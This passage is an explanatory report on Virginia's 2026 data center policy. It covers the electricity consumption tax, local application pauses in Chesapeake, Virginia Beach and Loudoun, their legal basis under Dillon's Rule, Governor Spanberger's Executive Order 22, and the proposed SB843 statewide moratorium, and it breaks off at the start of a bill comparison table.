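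The legislature adjourned on March 14 without a budget, and Spanberger called a special session for April 23. The two chambers had still not agreed by mid-June. On June 16 the Senate's finance committee offered to keep the exemption and charge data centers a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt of diesel generator capacity, or $3.5 million to $4.5 million for a site with 100 MW of generators. Three days later, Democratic leaders announced a different compromise, a tax on data centers' electricity use. Both chambers passed it on June 22, as ARLnow's *Virginia legislators propose new tax on data centers' power usage* (2026) reported, and Spanberger signed the budget on June 30, hours before the deadline.

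The industry had long defended the exemption by threatening to build elsewhere. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* attributed the Senate Democrats' confidence partly to the restrictions and moratoriums that other states were considering, which made the threat less convincing. The Senate got new revenue from the industry but not the repeal it had sought, and the House gave up its clean energy conditions.

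### The electricity tax

The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and runs from July 1, 2026, through June 30, 2028. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), it covers all the electricity a data center uses, whether the operator buys it or generates it. Sites with equipment to handle as little as 1 MW count as data centers, so many operators too small for the sales tax exemption must still pay. The SCC collects the tax monthly and made its first collection in September 2026, covering electricity used since July 1.

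The cost for a 100 MW facility depends on how steadily it runs. Blackwell put the industry's load factor at about 90 percent. For a data center that peaks at 100 MW:

- Average use: 100 MW × 0.90 = 90 MW, or 90,000 kilowatts
- Electricity used in a year: 90,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 788.4 million kilowatt-hours
- Tax: 788.4 million × $0.011 = about $8.7 million a year

The same facility would owe $9.6 million if it ran at full power every hour of the year, or $4.3 million if it were half empty and averaged 45 MW. Unlike the GS-5 minimum charges, the tax applies only to power the company uses.

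The Virginia General Assembly estimated that the tax would bring in $600 million a year, or $1.2 billion over the two-year budget, which is also the most the state can keep. To collect $600 million, the state must tax 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of about 6,200 MW. The 5,050 MW that JLARC estimated in 2024 would yield $487 million if demand stayed at that level all year, so the forecast depends on substantial growth since then. That growth is plausible because Dominion expected its data center demand to rise by about 17 percent in 2025 alone.

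If collections exceed $600 million, the SCC returns the excess, minus its administrative costs, to operators in proportion to what each paid. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* gives the example of a year in which the state collects $650 million and refunds $50 million. The 100 MW facility above would have paid about 1.3 percent of the total, so it would get back roughly $670,000, reducing its tax to about $8 million.

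The refund also limits how much the state gains from new data centers. Some of the revenue went to lowering health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians, and Yancey (2026) warned in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that this could give Virginia a reason to want more data centers. The concern is reasonable while collections are below $600 million. Above that amount, the state keeps no additional revenue from another data center, although legislators could raise the limit or come to depend on renewing the tax.

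Even at its maximum, the tax recovers less than 40% of the $1.6 billion a year that Lucas said the exemption cost. It also applies equally to older sites that buy little new equipment, even though the exemption is worth most to companies filling new buildings with servers. A company deciding whether to build in Virginia would still get the full exemption on its servers.

State senators said they would keep trying to repeal the exemption (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*). The budget also directed a joint subcommittee on tax policy to study the exemption and other ways to raise revenue from data centers. The subcommittee's recommendations are due by December 15, 2026, a month before the next session opens.

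## Cities and counties pause applications, September 2025 to November 2026

The legislature put off HB1515 until 2027, but officials in at least six Virginia localities voted to pause data center applications between September 2025 and November 2026. No state law expressly allowed them to do so, and some of the pauses stop much less than the word "moratorium" implies.

Three of the six cities and counties that paused applications are in Hampton Roads, the group of coastal cities around Norfolk. Suffolk was the first of the three to do so. McNamara (2026), in *Suffolk to temporarily ban data centers*, reported in June that the city council would not consider applications until its planners finished writing rules for the industry. Chesapeake and Virginia Beach followed within two months.

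### Chesapeake's hold and its zoning change

In June 2025 developer Doug Fuller asked Chesapeake's council to approve a 350,000-square-foot data center in the Great Bridge area. He said he had contacted communities in Ashburn, in Loudoun County, and that property values there had held up and noise had not been a serious problem. Dozens of opponents came to speak, and the council rejected the project 7-0, according to WTKR, a Norfolk television station.

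City staff and the Planning Commission then spent months drafting standards for future projects. On July 8, 2026, the commission recommended confining data centers to industrial districts, with new rules on noise, setbacks, water use and landscaping. Residents complained that they had little time to read the draft and that it did too little to protect them.

Guerra (2026) reported in *Chesapeake Delays Data Center Applications* that Chesapeake's city council voted 9-0 on July 21, 2026, for Resolution 26-R-042. The resolution delays consideration of data center applications that need a rezoning or a conditional use permit, the city's term for a special use permit. The delay lasts eight months or until the council adopts a data center policy, whichever comes first, so it will end by March 21, 2027.

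City Attorney Catherine Lindley explained that the hold would last eight months because Virginia law generally gives a locality 12 months to act on such an application, and she wanted the city to finish its policy within that time. A company that applied on the day of the vote could expect a decision by July 21, 2027, four months after the last possible day of the hold. The 12 months would run out during the hold only for applications filed before late March 2026.

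Some residents suspected that members also wanted to keep the issue out of the November election, when five of the council's nine seats were on the ballot. One speaker, Ozan Duran, told members they had already had four years to write protections, according to WMRA's *Chesapeake City Council approves 8-month hold on data center applications* (2026). Data centers remained an election issue, and all five winners had signed a petition opposing them, according to Holly's *All 5 Chesapeake council winners say they oppose data centers* (2026).

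Chesapeake's July resolution also left a large gap, because the hold did not apply to data centers in several office, business and industrial districts, where zoning allowed them by right.

The council closed that gap on August 18 with a zoning ordinance, also passed 9-0. The Planning Commission had recommended allowing data centers around Fentress Airfield with a conditional use permit. Nearly 40 people spoke against the commission's recommendations, and the council adopted a stricter version offered by Councilmember Amanda Newins. Her version removed the Fentress provision, ended by-right approval throughout the city and barred data centers from using groundwater. The council left setback distances and noise limits for later, according to WVTF's *Chesapeake moves to restrict data center development, Virginia Beach presses pause* (2026).

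The groundwater rule was a response to Praetorian Fund's announcement the week before that it had bought a 4,000-acre tract in southeastern Chesapeake. The fund, an investor and developer, owns a data center company but had not disclosed its plans for the property. The tract has no public utility connections, so a data center there might otherwise have relied on wells. City officials said the July hold already covered the site.

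The August ordinance will probably matter more than the July hold because the hold will expire by spring, while the ordinance's requirement for a council vote will remain until a future council repeals it.

### Virginia Beach's year-long pause

Virginia Beach's council voted unanimously for its own pause on the same day in August. The city's zoning code did not define data centers. In May, John Coston, the chair of the city's Planning Commission, had warned the council in a letter that companies could build them by right in industrial districts.

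On June 2 Virginia Beach Mayor Bobby Dyer said the city was telling data centers "hell no." WHRO's *Massive data centers aren’t welcome in Virginia Beach, council signals* (2026) reported that council members wanted to prohibit only very large facilities and to protect the city's undersea cable business. Virginia Beach is a landing point for undersea internet cables, which need data centers near the shore.

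To do that, the city must decide what size of data center is too large. Staff told the Planning Commission on August 12 that they had found no established best practices for definitions, setbacks or noise thresholds and would look at what other localities had done. The council adopted the pause to give staff time for this work.

Under the resolution, the city will not consider permits for new data centers for 12 months or until it has an ordinance regulating them, so the pause will end by August 18, 2027. It does not affect existing facilities such as Globalinx, which handles traffic from the undersea cables, according to WTKR's *Virginia Beach city council approves 12-month moratorium on new data center applications*. A week before the vote, the city's development authority agreed to sell Globalinx nine acres for a later expansion.

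Chesapeake delayed only the votes its council controls, then changed its zoning to address by-right projects. Virginia Beach addressed those projects directly with a temporary resolution, which stops more construction immediately but has a weaker legal basis.

### Fluvanna and Loudoun

Fluvanna, a largely rural county southeast of Charlottesville, adopted the first of the six pauses. Its supervisors approved a moratorium in September 2025 while they considered changes to the zoning rules, according to W.Media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). That was four months before Delegate Irene Shin introduced HB1515.

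A pause in Loudoun affects far more construction. The county had over 250 data centers by July 2026, with 53 million square feet of development, more than double the 2021 figure. Its supervisors had already tightened the rules on March 18, 2025, when they ended by-right approval and required a special exception for new data centers, with hearings before both the planning commission and the board. Applications already under review on February 12, 2025, were exempt if the site was more than 500 feet from homes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

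The county then began a second round of changes, covering where data centers and substations may go, on-site power generation, batteries, noise and building heights. It expects to finish in spring 2027. In July 2026 Supervisor Juli Briskman proposed pausing all data center applications in the meantime, including those for site plans and substations. The board voted 6-1 to have staff study the idea and report back on September 15.

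Briskman credited data center taxes with fully funding the county's schools, adding millions of dollars to its housing fund and paying for a $16 million crisis center. But she said the county had become "fiscally over reliant on data centers", according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026).

In September the board also took up the projects it had exempted in 2025. Briskman and Supervisor Laura Tekrony wanted to end the exemption for 23 unbuilt data centers. Each would then have needed public hearings and a final board vote, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* said the plan would have halted the projects, which is an overstatement because they could still have sought approval under the new rules.

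The supervisors put off the decision until October 6 and asked the county attorney for advice, because they feared lawsuits. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, warned that changing the rules for these projects would create uncertainty and could damage the county's reputation with business. The exemption was still in place in November.

The board adopted the broader pause on November 17 by a vote of seven to one, with one abstention, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. The supervisors backdated the pause to September 15, so it ends in September 2027. Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, therefore gave its length as 12 months, while Yurrita (2026), in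 *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, gave it as 10, the time left after the vote.

When the board voted, the county had 33 pending applications:

- 10 for data centers
- 10 for a data center and a substation together
- 12 for substations not meant solely to keep the grid reliable
- 1 for a substation meant to keep the grid reliable

ServerNews described the county as refusing new applications, while Cornfield described it as delaying approvals. If the county were only refusing new applications, the applications from the companies behind those 33 would still move forward.

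Loudoun is also taking a financial risk that Chesapeake and Virginia Beach are not. Its 2027 budget counts on $1.3 billion connected to data centers, about 40 percent of all revenue. A one-year pause would not remove that money, because the county would still tax existing buildings and operators regularly replace their servers. But it would slow later revenue growth, which the county has used to lower its property tax rate.

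### The end of the Digital Gateway

Prince William County's supervisors had considered a pause in 2023 and rejected it. The dispute was mainly over the Digital Gateway, a plan for as much as 27.6 million square feet of data centers on 2,100 acres of rural land near Manassas National Battlefield Park. That is about half the data center space in all of Loudoun County in 2026. Opponents of the project supported the pause because it would have left the decision to the board taking office in 2024, which they expected to be more skeptical, DCist reported. Critics of the pause worried that it would also slow other kinds of development. The outgoing board approved the Gateway rezonings that December.

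Residents fought the project in an election and in court. Deshundra Jefferson, a critic of the Gateway, beat board chair Ann Wheeler in a Democratic primary and became chair in January 2024. Neighbors sued, and in August 2025 a circuit court judge voided the rezonings because the county had not properly notified the public of the hearing. In a separate case, opponents challenged the project's effect on the battlefield.

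On April 14, 2026, the supervisors voted to give up the county's appeal. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Chap Petersen, a former state legislator who represented the American Battlefield Trust, as saying he considered the project dead. He acknowledged that the developers could still appeal on their own but argued that they could not raise the same issues without the county. Petersen was on the winning side and had reason to sound confident, but the developers had lost both the rezonings and the county's help in defending them.

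The judge's decision was about notice, so it does not establish that a county may refuse or delay data centers in general. But it shows that a procedural mistake can undo a zoning decision years later, and a county that rushes through restrictions on data centers could lose them the same way.

Prince William County never adopted a pause. On June 9 the supervisors began rewriting the rules for the Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District, where the county had allowed data centers by right for nearly ten years. They voted unanimously on September 22 to end those automatic approvals, according to Lewis in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

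### What state law lets a locality do

Under Dillon's Rule, a county can pause applications only if a state law gives it that power, either expressly or by clear implication. If a court reasonably doubts that the power exists, the county loses. Virginia gives localities broad authority to write zoning rules but no general authority to suspend those rules while they write new ones.

Venable reported that Loudoun's county attorney, Leo Rogers, told the board in July that moratoriums are not legal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, and that the Supreme Court of Virginia had found them generally not permitted. In the best-known case, *Board of Supervisors v. Horne* (1975), the court struck down a Fairfax County ordinance that suspended the filing of site plans and subdivision plats while the county revised its planning rules. A county that stops accepting data center site plans while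 it rewrites its zoning is doing something very similar.

Rogers cited an earlier delay of building permits in Virginia Beach during a water crisis as an example of when a moratorium might be justified. The city's current pause has a weaker justification because, although Dyer mentioned the water supply, the council's stated purpose was to study the industry and write regulations.

Refusing to accept applications carries the most legal risk. The 12-month deadline that Lindley described runs from the date of an application, so it never starts if the city refuses to take the application. The risk is greater for by-right projects, which need no vote and which Rogers thought a pause probably could not cover. Virginia Beach was most worried about these projects.

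Chesapeake's July hold is easier to defend because the council still has to decide each application and is using time that state law already allows. This approach works only until an application's deadline passes. If Loudoun delays votes on applications that were pending before September 15, 2026, some will pass the 12-month mark before the pause ends, unless the applicants agree to wait. The county also expects to need several more months after the pause to clear the backlog.

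Prince William Supervisor Kenny Boddye seems to have thought that even this kind of delay needed firmer support. In August he asked state leaders for explicit authority to defer decisions on data centers and other projects that use a lot of power or water while officials study the effects (Kiser, 2026, *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects*).

Amending the zoning ordinance is the safest course, because state law expressly allows it. The resolution Prince William County (2026) used for its own amendment cites two sections of the state code that let a board change its zoning when public necessity, convenience, general welfare or good zoning practice requires it. Chesapeake's August ordinance and Loudoun's 2025 amendment used this power to end by-right approval.

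An amendment has drawbacks too. Drafting, notice and hearings take months, during which companies can file under the old rules. The amendment may not apply to a project whose owner already has a vested right to build, and it may not go as far as some residents want. Lindley told Chesapeake's council that state law lets the city regulate where and how companies build data centers but not ban them outright. Front Royal, a town in the Shenandoah Valley, may test that limit. It adopted a pause in June and in July was drafting a policy to exclude data centers from every zoning district.

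Large Maryland counties have more freedom than Virginia counties to pause data centers. They have home rule, a general grant of power from the state, so they do not need a specific state law for each action. Montgomery County's executive ordered a six-month pause in June 2026. The county council replaced it the next month with an 18-month moratorium, which The Banner expected to be harder for developers to challenge. Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium, the longest in the state, according to *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development* (Azha, 2026). Developers can still challenge these pauses in court by arguing that a county misused its power, but not, as they can in Virginia, by arguing that it never had that power.

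### Why some want a state law and others prefer local choice

The legal doubt is one reason some Virginians want the legislature to act. The General Assembly is not subject to Dillon's Rule, so it could impose a moratorium itself or give localities clear authority to impose their own. Boddye asked for that authority, while Spotsylvania County's supervisors urged the state to adopt a moratorium.

When the pauses end is another problem. Chesapeake's will end by March 2027, before a law passed in the next session would normally take effect in July. Virginia Beach's will last until August at the latest and Loudoun's until September. Most counties have no pause at all, so a developer who can't apply in one county can apply in another. If the new site is also in Dominion's territory, customers in the first county will still share the cost of the power plants the data center needs.

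Environmental groups treated the local votes as a step toward a statewide halt. In *Chesapeake Pauses Data Center Approvals Amid Growing Calls for Virginia Statewide Moratorium*, CCAN Action Fund called Chesapeake's decision a model for state lawmakers. The group wants Virginia to stop new approvals until it has enforceable standards for siting, environmental protection and public involvement. Virginia Beach also had a local pause, but residents marched there in October for a statewide one.

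The case for local choice is that places want different things from the industry. Virginia Beach wants to keep its cable businesses, and a statewide halt with no exception for small data centers could prevent those businesses from expanding. Councilmember Joash Schulman supported the city's pause but said he also wanted to leave room for new investment, WTKR reported. Loudoun depends on data center taxes more than any other county, and its supervisors can adjust their rules with that in mind.

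Local officials can also stop projects without a moratorium where they have kept the right to vote on them. Chesapeake rejected its only proposal in 2025. Amazon dropped a large data center in Loudoun in late October 2026 because county officials opposed it. Voters can replace a board that approves too many projects, as they did in Prince William. But the old board there approved the Gateway before it left office, and residents had to get a court to overturn the decision.

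## The governor rejects a ban and orders new rules, July to September 2026

A statewide moratorium would need Governor Abigail Spanberger's support, or enough votes in the legislature to override her veto. She came out against bans in early July 2026, days after signing the budget that taxes data centers' electricity use. She described bans to Politico as "walking away from the table", according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026).

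The governor rejected a ban on grounds of economic growth and national security. She said the industry was critical to Virginia's economy and to the country's lead in technology, and that the budget preserved it while making companies "pay their fair share." She seems to be arguing that Virginia can win concessions from companies that want to build there, but would have nothing to offer them under a ban.

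That argument works better against a permanent ban than against the temporary halt many Virginians wanted. HB1515, the first moratorium bill, would have expired by July 2028, and companies waiting to build would have had good reason to negotiate over the rules that came next. The economic argument does apply to a temporary halt, because a company with money to spend in 2027 might build in another state rather than wait. But building in other states was becoming less certain too. McGuireWoods (2026) counted moratorium bills in at least 15 states by September, along with bans or restrictions in more than 100 local jurisdictions.

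### Pressure over the summer

In mid-July Spanberger urged the State Corporation Commission to charge data centers for the new transmission lines they require (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Spanberger Calls on Data Centers to Pay for New Transmission Infrastructure*, 2026). The commission later agreed in part, requiring data centers and other large customers to pay for lines that serve only them (FOX 5 DC, *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*).

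Protesters at the state Capitol that month wanted the state to go further. Sarah Ahmed of the Virginia League of Conservation Voters demanded "an immediate pause on all state data center permitting" unless officials adopted stronger rules, according to The Daily Signal's *Virginians Question Power-Hungry Data Centers' Expansion*.

Then the state released a study of the Potomac Aquifer, the largest in eastern Virginia. DEQ scientists had concluded that a data center with evaporative cooling was unlikely to find enough reliable groundwater anywhere in the region. Evaporative cooling uses up water, so it needs a constant new supply. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Study on Data Centers Calls for Tighter Water Regulations* (2026) reported that the state's delay in releasing the study had raised concerns about transparency. A commentary published by News From The States suggested that Spanberger's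 administration had tried to suppress it.

State senators asked Governor Spanberger to call a special session on groundwater. Senator Glen Sturtevant, a Republican, wanted an immediate statewide moratorium, and Senator Louise Lucas, the chamber's president pro tempore, said the idea deserved serious consideration, according to Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia’s Data Center Boom*. Lucas is one of the most powerful Democrats in the legislature, so Spanberger could no longer treat a moratorium as a demand only from outside groups.

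### Executive Order 22

On September 18 Spanberger signed Executive Order 22 and announced a wider plan, the Data Center Accountability Framework. She said the industry had been expanding "without a coordinated or clear plan" for its effects on Virginians (Krishnan 2026, *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia’s Data Center Boom*). The order also created a task force on AI's risks to jobs, privacy and cybersecurity.

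Parts of the plan took effect that day. Others assign work to state agencies, and many of the strongest are proposals that the General Assembly would have to pass in 2027. *Virginia's Data Center Crossroads* (2026), a post on the Virginia political blog Bearing Drift, described the order as ending by-right approval for large data centers, but Krishnan lists that change among the governor's proposals.

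The table below draws on the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22 (2026)*, Krishnan's article, and a longer account, All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026).

| Subject | In force at once | Work for state agencies | Proposals for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | No new state agreements that hide key facts about a project | Model questions and disclosure forms for localities | A ban on secrecy agreements between localities and developers |
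| Local approval | Nothing | Advice on planning and public involvement | Local approval for every data center above 25 MW |
| State support | No site or fast-track help for new projects of 25 MW or more | None | An end to the same help by law |
| Electricity | Nothing | Talks with utilities, the SCC and PJM about protecting households | A larger share of costs for big customers; limits on on-site gas power |
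| Noise and air | Nothing | Faster noise rules; a review of backup generators | Tougher standards for emissions |
| Water | Scarcity status for eastern Virginia's groundwater area | Criteria for naming other scarcity areas | Standards for water use |
| Jobs | Nothing | Standards and reporting on local hiring and contractors | None |

A nondisclosure agreement can keep a project's power needs or water use from the public while officials discuss a site with the developer. State agencies under the governor may no longer sign or require agreements that conceal public incentives, expected resource use or effects on the community. The rule does not affect existing agreements or apply to counties and cities, which often negotiate with developers directly. The governor wants to extend the rule to these local governments by law, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data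 center secrecy* (2026).

For now, localities will get a toolkit, which the state's chief energy officer must publish within 120 days, by January 16, 2027. It will suggest questions to ask developers about electricity, water, generators, noise and traffic. It will also include models for community benefits agreements, in which a developer promises money or other help to the place where it builds. The order provides only models for "voluntary and enforceable" agreements, although *Spanberger Unveils Sweeping Virginia Data Center Rules, AI Task Force* (Gatz, 2026) reported that Virginia would require them. A requirement would probably need a law.

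The proposal on by-right approval would change the most. Any data center using more than 25 MW would need approval from local officials, even where the zoning already allows it, so neighbors of a project like the one in Ashland would get a local decision before it could go ahead. Most small data centers would be exempt. If the bill applies the limit to each building instead of the whole site, a developer could avoid it by putting up several smaller buildings.

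The order has its own 25 MW limit, which applies to state help. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state agency that recruits businesses, may not offer new data centers of that size expedited permitting or help through the state's program for preparing industrial sites. The order does not expressly cancel approvals the state has already given, and it does not change the sales tax exemption.

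On electricity, the order mostly tells officials to talk to the decision-makers. Spanberger's proposals go further and would have developers make larger financial commitments up front, which would discourage them from reserving power for projects they may never build. Dominion's GS-5 rate class will already impose such commitments, so the proposal would matter most for customers outside that class.

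She also wants to close loopholes that let on-site gas plants avoid the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a multistate program that makes power plants pay for their carbon emissions, according to the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Governor Spanberger Unveils Strong New Data Center Requirements* (2026). Under her plan, according to Bearing Drift, companies that get clean power sooner than the law requires and cut their generator emissions would have priority for grid connections, while those that fall short would pay double the electricity tax. For a typical 100 MW data center, the tax would rise from about $8.7 million a year to $17.4 million, before any refund.

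The noise and generator provisions assign work to agencies but do not yet set any limits. Agencies must count backup generators, record their fuel and operating hours, and study their combined effect on air quality where many sites are close together. Studying whole clusters could reveal problems that DEQ misses when it reviews permit applications one at a time. The order requires agencies to consider stronger permits, monitoring and public disclosure, but not to adopt any of them.

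The water provision builds on an existing legislative requirement. According to Greenberg Traurig, the 2026 budget requires DEQ to set criteria by July 1, 2027, for "Cooling Water Scarcity Areas", where evaporation from cooling could harm other water users. Data centers in those areas must use air cooling, closed loops that recirculate the same water, or something more efficient, "to the maximum extent practicable." The budget already singled out eastern Virginia, so the order mainly speeds up the work there.

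### What a governor can do alone

A governor can direct how executive agencies use the discretion that state law gives them. The nondisclosure ban and the limits on site help are the easiest measures to order, since both concern the state's own dealings with developers. Spanberger cannot rewrite a county's zoning or raise a tax by executive order. She also cannot tell the SCC how to decide a case, because the commission is independent and the legislature elects its members. Agencies can write new regulations only where a statute gives them authority, and they normally must take public comment first.

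It is less clear whether she could have paused state permits, as Ahmed demanded. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, took a more limited step, ordering his environmental agency to review a data center's permit application only if the developer had local approval and had made a binding commitment to meet state standards, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order*. A similar order in Virginia could face a legal challenge, because a company that meets the air quality limits has a strong claim to its permit. Spanberger's order did not include such a restriction.

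She had the power to call a special session, which could have passed a moratorium before January, but she chose to take her proposals to the regular session. Until the legislature acts, her successor could rescind her restrictions by executive order, just as her Executive Order 22 rescinded one of Glenn Youngkin's orders.

### The first reactions

Many supporters of a moratorium liked the plan's provisions but objected to its omissions. The Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance welcomed the order but pointed out that it would not stop projects already in motion, including Google's proposed campus in Botetourt County, All Virginia News reported. The group called for a special session and a moratorium. Other critics noted that the plan did not cap the power new data centers could use or change the tax exemption, according to Krishnan.

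Not all environmental groups judged the governor's plan by whether it included a moratorium. Jay Ford of the Chesapeake Bay Foundation called her actions "a historic step" and urged legislators to pass her proposals and go further. The Democratic blog Blue Virginia's first post about the plan, *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives* (lowkell, 2026), called it "really excellent overall" but noted that it lacked the pause many people wanted.

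The industry had already endorsed the general aim of protecting other electricity customers. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, supported an affordable and reliable grid "for the benefit of all ratepayers" in its July statement about a White House pledge, *DCC Statement on Ratepayer Protection Pledge 2.0* (2026). That commits its members to little, since the dispute in Virginia is over how much of the cost they should pay. Gatz asked whether developers would absorb the added expense, move to another part of Virginia or leave the state. The answer depends on bills the legislature has yet to pass.

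The order did not require local governments to change anything, and some continued with their own stricter measures. Four days after the order, Prince William County's supervisors ended by-right approval in their data center district, which is close to what Spanberger wants statewide. Loudoun's board adopted its pause in November.

### Which complaints the plan would answer

If agencies carry out the order in full, it could help people who live with noise and diesel exhaust a good deal. A state noise standard that counted low frequencies could restrict the hum that county limits often miss. The benefit would depend on whether the standard covered existing buildings. Spanberger said her rules would apply mainly to future projects, though she expected older sites to comply over time.

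The water rules are a direct response to the aquifer study, but they may not help people in western Virginia. The Daily Signal reported that Google's Botetourt campus could use 2 million gallons a day. That would be 730 million gallons a year, three times the highest use JLARC found at any building in 2023. Botetourt is outside the eastern groundwater area, and the protester quoted in the article was worried about a reservoir. The cooling rules would apply there only if the state also named the area a scarcity zone.

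Botetourt is also a hard case for the secrecy rules, because the county itself negotiated with Google. The proposed law would cover a county's future agreements but could not give residents a say in a deal the county has already made.

The order does the least about electricity bills. Even if the legislature passed every proposal and data centers paid for all the lines and plants built for them, their demand could still make power scarcer and more expensive for everyone in the region. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation says Dominion expects to sell 51 percent of its electricity to data centers by 2035. A cap on new demand would address the risk of higher prices more directly, but it would help less if data centers moved elsewhere in the PJM region.

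Spanberger's plan also would not give any state body the job of deciding whether a large project should go ahead. The Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition asks for a state review of regional effects, in addition to the local review, in *Four Pillars of Data Center Reform* (2026). Under Spanberger's plan, county officials would get better information and a vote on more projects, but they could still approve a data center that raised costs or used up water for people in the next county.

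The critics' best argument is that companies can rush to win approvals before a new law takes effect, as they did before DEQ tightened its generator standards. A law passed in the 2027 session would normally take effect on July 1, more than nine months after the order. The state can require cleaner generators at a data center after it opens, but if the owner has a vested right to build, a later law will probably come too late to give the neighbors a vote on whether it should be built there.

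## The moratorium bills filed for the 2027 session

On October 13, 2026, Senator Russet Perry of Loudoun County released a draft of Senate Bill 843, which would stop the approval of new data centers for three years. Spanberger's order, signed less than a month earlier, had not included such a halt. Senator Danica Roem, who had asked for a state study in 2023, joined Perry in filing the bill.

In Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026), Perry complains that the industry grew for years without guardrails while families' electric bills rose and transmission lines threatened homes, schools, churches and farms. She said the state cannot keep "rubber-stamping new data centers" when it has failed to manage the existing ones. "Rubber-stamping" fits site plans and air permits better than rezonings, which elected officials sometimes reject. She wants to give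 Virginia three years to plan for the industry's effects on the grid, transmission lines and customers' bills.

Legislators could address electricity bills without a moratorium. Cardinal News (2026) described two proposals from the previous session that would have made data centers solely responsible for the costs of their power demand. Delegate John McAuliff, a Loudoun Democrat, introduced HB503, and Senator Richard Stuart, a Westmoreland County Republican, introduced SB466. Neither proposal would have addressed the placement of transmission lines next to schools.

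### What SB843 would stop

The bill would bar localities from approving a data center's rezoning, special exception, special use permit or site plan. *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (Scott, 2026) also lists plans of development. Like HB1515, the bill would cover by-right projects because it includes site plans. It would also avoid the Dillon's Rule problem that local pauses face, but it would not give localities the choice that Prince William Supervisor Kenny Boddye had asked for.

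Localities could still accept applications, hold hearings and reject projects. They might have to reject some to meet the 12-month deadline for rezoning decisions. A county that received an application in October 2026 would have to decide by October 2027, when it could no longer approve the project. Most developers would probably agree to wait rather than be rejected, but the bill would work more smoothly if it suspended the deadline.

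The section on state agencies is broader. Potomac Local News reports that it would bar the state from issuing "any permit, certificate, registration, license, or other approval" for developing or siting a data center, or for its electric distribution service, interconnection, on-site generation or related services. According to Scott, this would bind the SCC, DEQ and every other state agency.

The word "registration" could greatly affect builders, because a company that disturbs an acre or more of land must normally register with DEQ for coverage under a statewide stormwater permit. The current permit expires on June 30, 2029, in the middle of the proposed halt. A company building a large campus in phases might start legally in early 2027 but be unable to renew its coverage two years later.

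The moratorium could also affect existing data centers. An operator that wants to replace old generators, or add equipment to clean their exhaust, may need a new or amended air permit. The aim is clearly to pause new facilities only, as Thompson (2026) describes in *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*. But if "data center development" also covers work at existing sites, the halt could delay some of the pollution controls that neighbors want.

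#### Power lines, connections and on-site plants

The sections on electricity are the hardest to interpret. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reports that SB843 would stop distribution lines, on-site power and related projects that "solely serve" data centers. Distribution lines carry power at lower voltages from a substation to nearby customers. The halt would apply to a new line that supplied only a data center, but apparently not to one that also supplied 500 homes. That distinction protects the homes, but it also gives utilities and developers a reason to design lines that serve a few other customers.

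Large transmission lines would mostly escape the halt for the same reason. They usually become part of the wider grid, even when they are built mainly for data centers. *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (Krishnan, 2026) describes the bill as covering "related energy infrastructure", which could include a transmission line to a single campus. But many of the lines Perry complains about would serve data centers that counties have already approved, and the SCC could probably keep approving those lines.

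A ban on state approvals may also do little to stop ordinary connections, because Dominion normally connects customers to its distribution system without seeking SCC approval for each one. To stop them, SB843 would have to restrict the utility itself or suspend its duty to serve. Otherwise Dominion could argue, with some justification, that the law requires it to keep connecting customers.

On-site power is a simpler case because gas turbines and other fuel-burning plants need air permits, and larger plants usually need further state approval. Developers facing a long wait for a grid connection increasingly want to generate their own electricity, and the bill would stop them from doing so.

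#### Dates, size and exemptions

SB843's halt would begin on July 1, 2027, and end automatically on July 1, 2030. Whether it applied to a project would depend on when officials approved the application, whereas DEQ's new generator standard depended on when the company filed it. A developer would need a decision by June 30, 2027, and the bill's release gave it 261 days' notice. Boards of supervisors would therefore face pressure to schedule votes in the spring, though a board that opposed a project could decline to speed up its vote.

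Neither Potomac Local News nor Scott mentions a minimum size for the data centers covered. Shin and Roem's two earlier bills, HB1515 and SB94, used a definition from a section of the state code on local property taxes. It covers facilities that mainly store, manage and process digital data and have equipment to handle at least 1 MW of power and cooling. A hospital's server room would not qualify, because data processing is not the hospital's main service, but a small building for undersea cable traffic in Virginia Beach might well. If SB843 used the same definition, it would cover many projects below the 25 MW limit in Spanberger's plan.

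Those two accounts also mention no exemption for projects already under way, and no agency required to write the plan Perry wants. Roem, one of the bill's two sponsors, did exempt applications filed before a cut-off date when she first introduced SB94. Without a duty to plan, legislators could reach July 2030 with the same rules they had in 2027, and localities would begin approving three years of delayed applications.

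### How it compares with HB1515

Virginia Mercury's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026) reported in mid-October that lawmakers had filed several bills to pause data center development, partly because some thought the governor's plan was too weak. SB843 received most of the attention. Lawmakers can also still consider HB1515, Delegate Irene Shin's bill from January, because a House committee carried it over to the 2027 session.

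| | SB843 | HB1515 |
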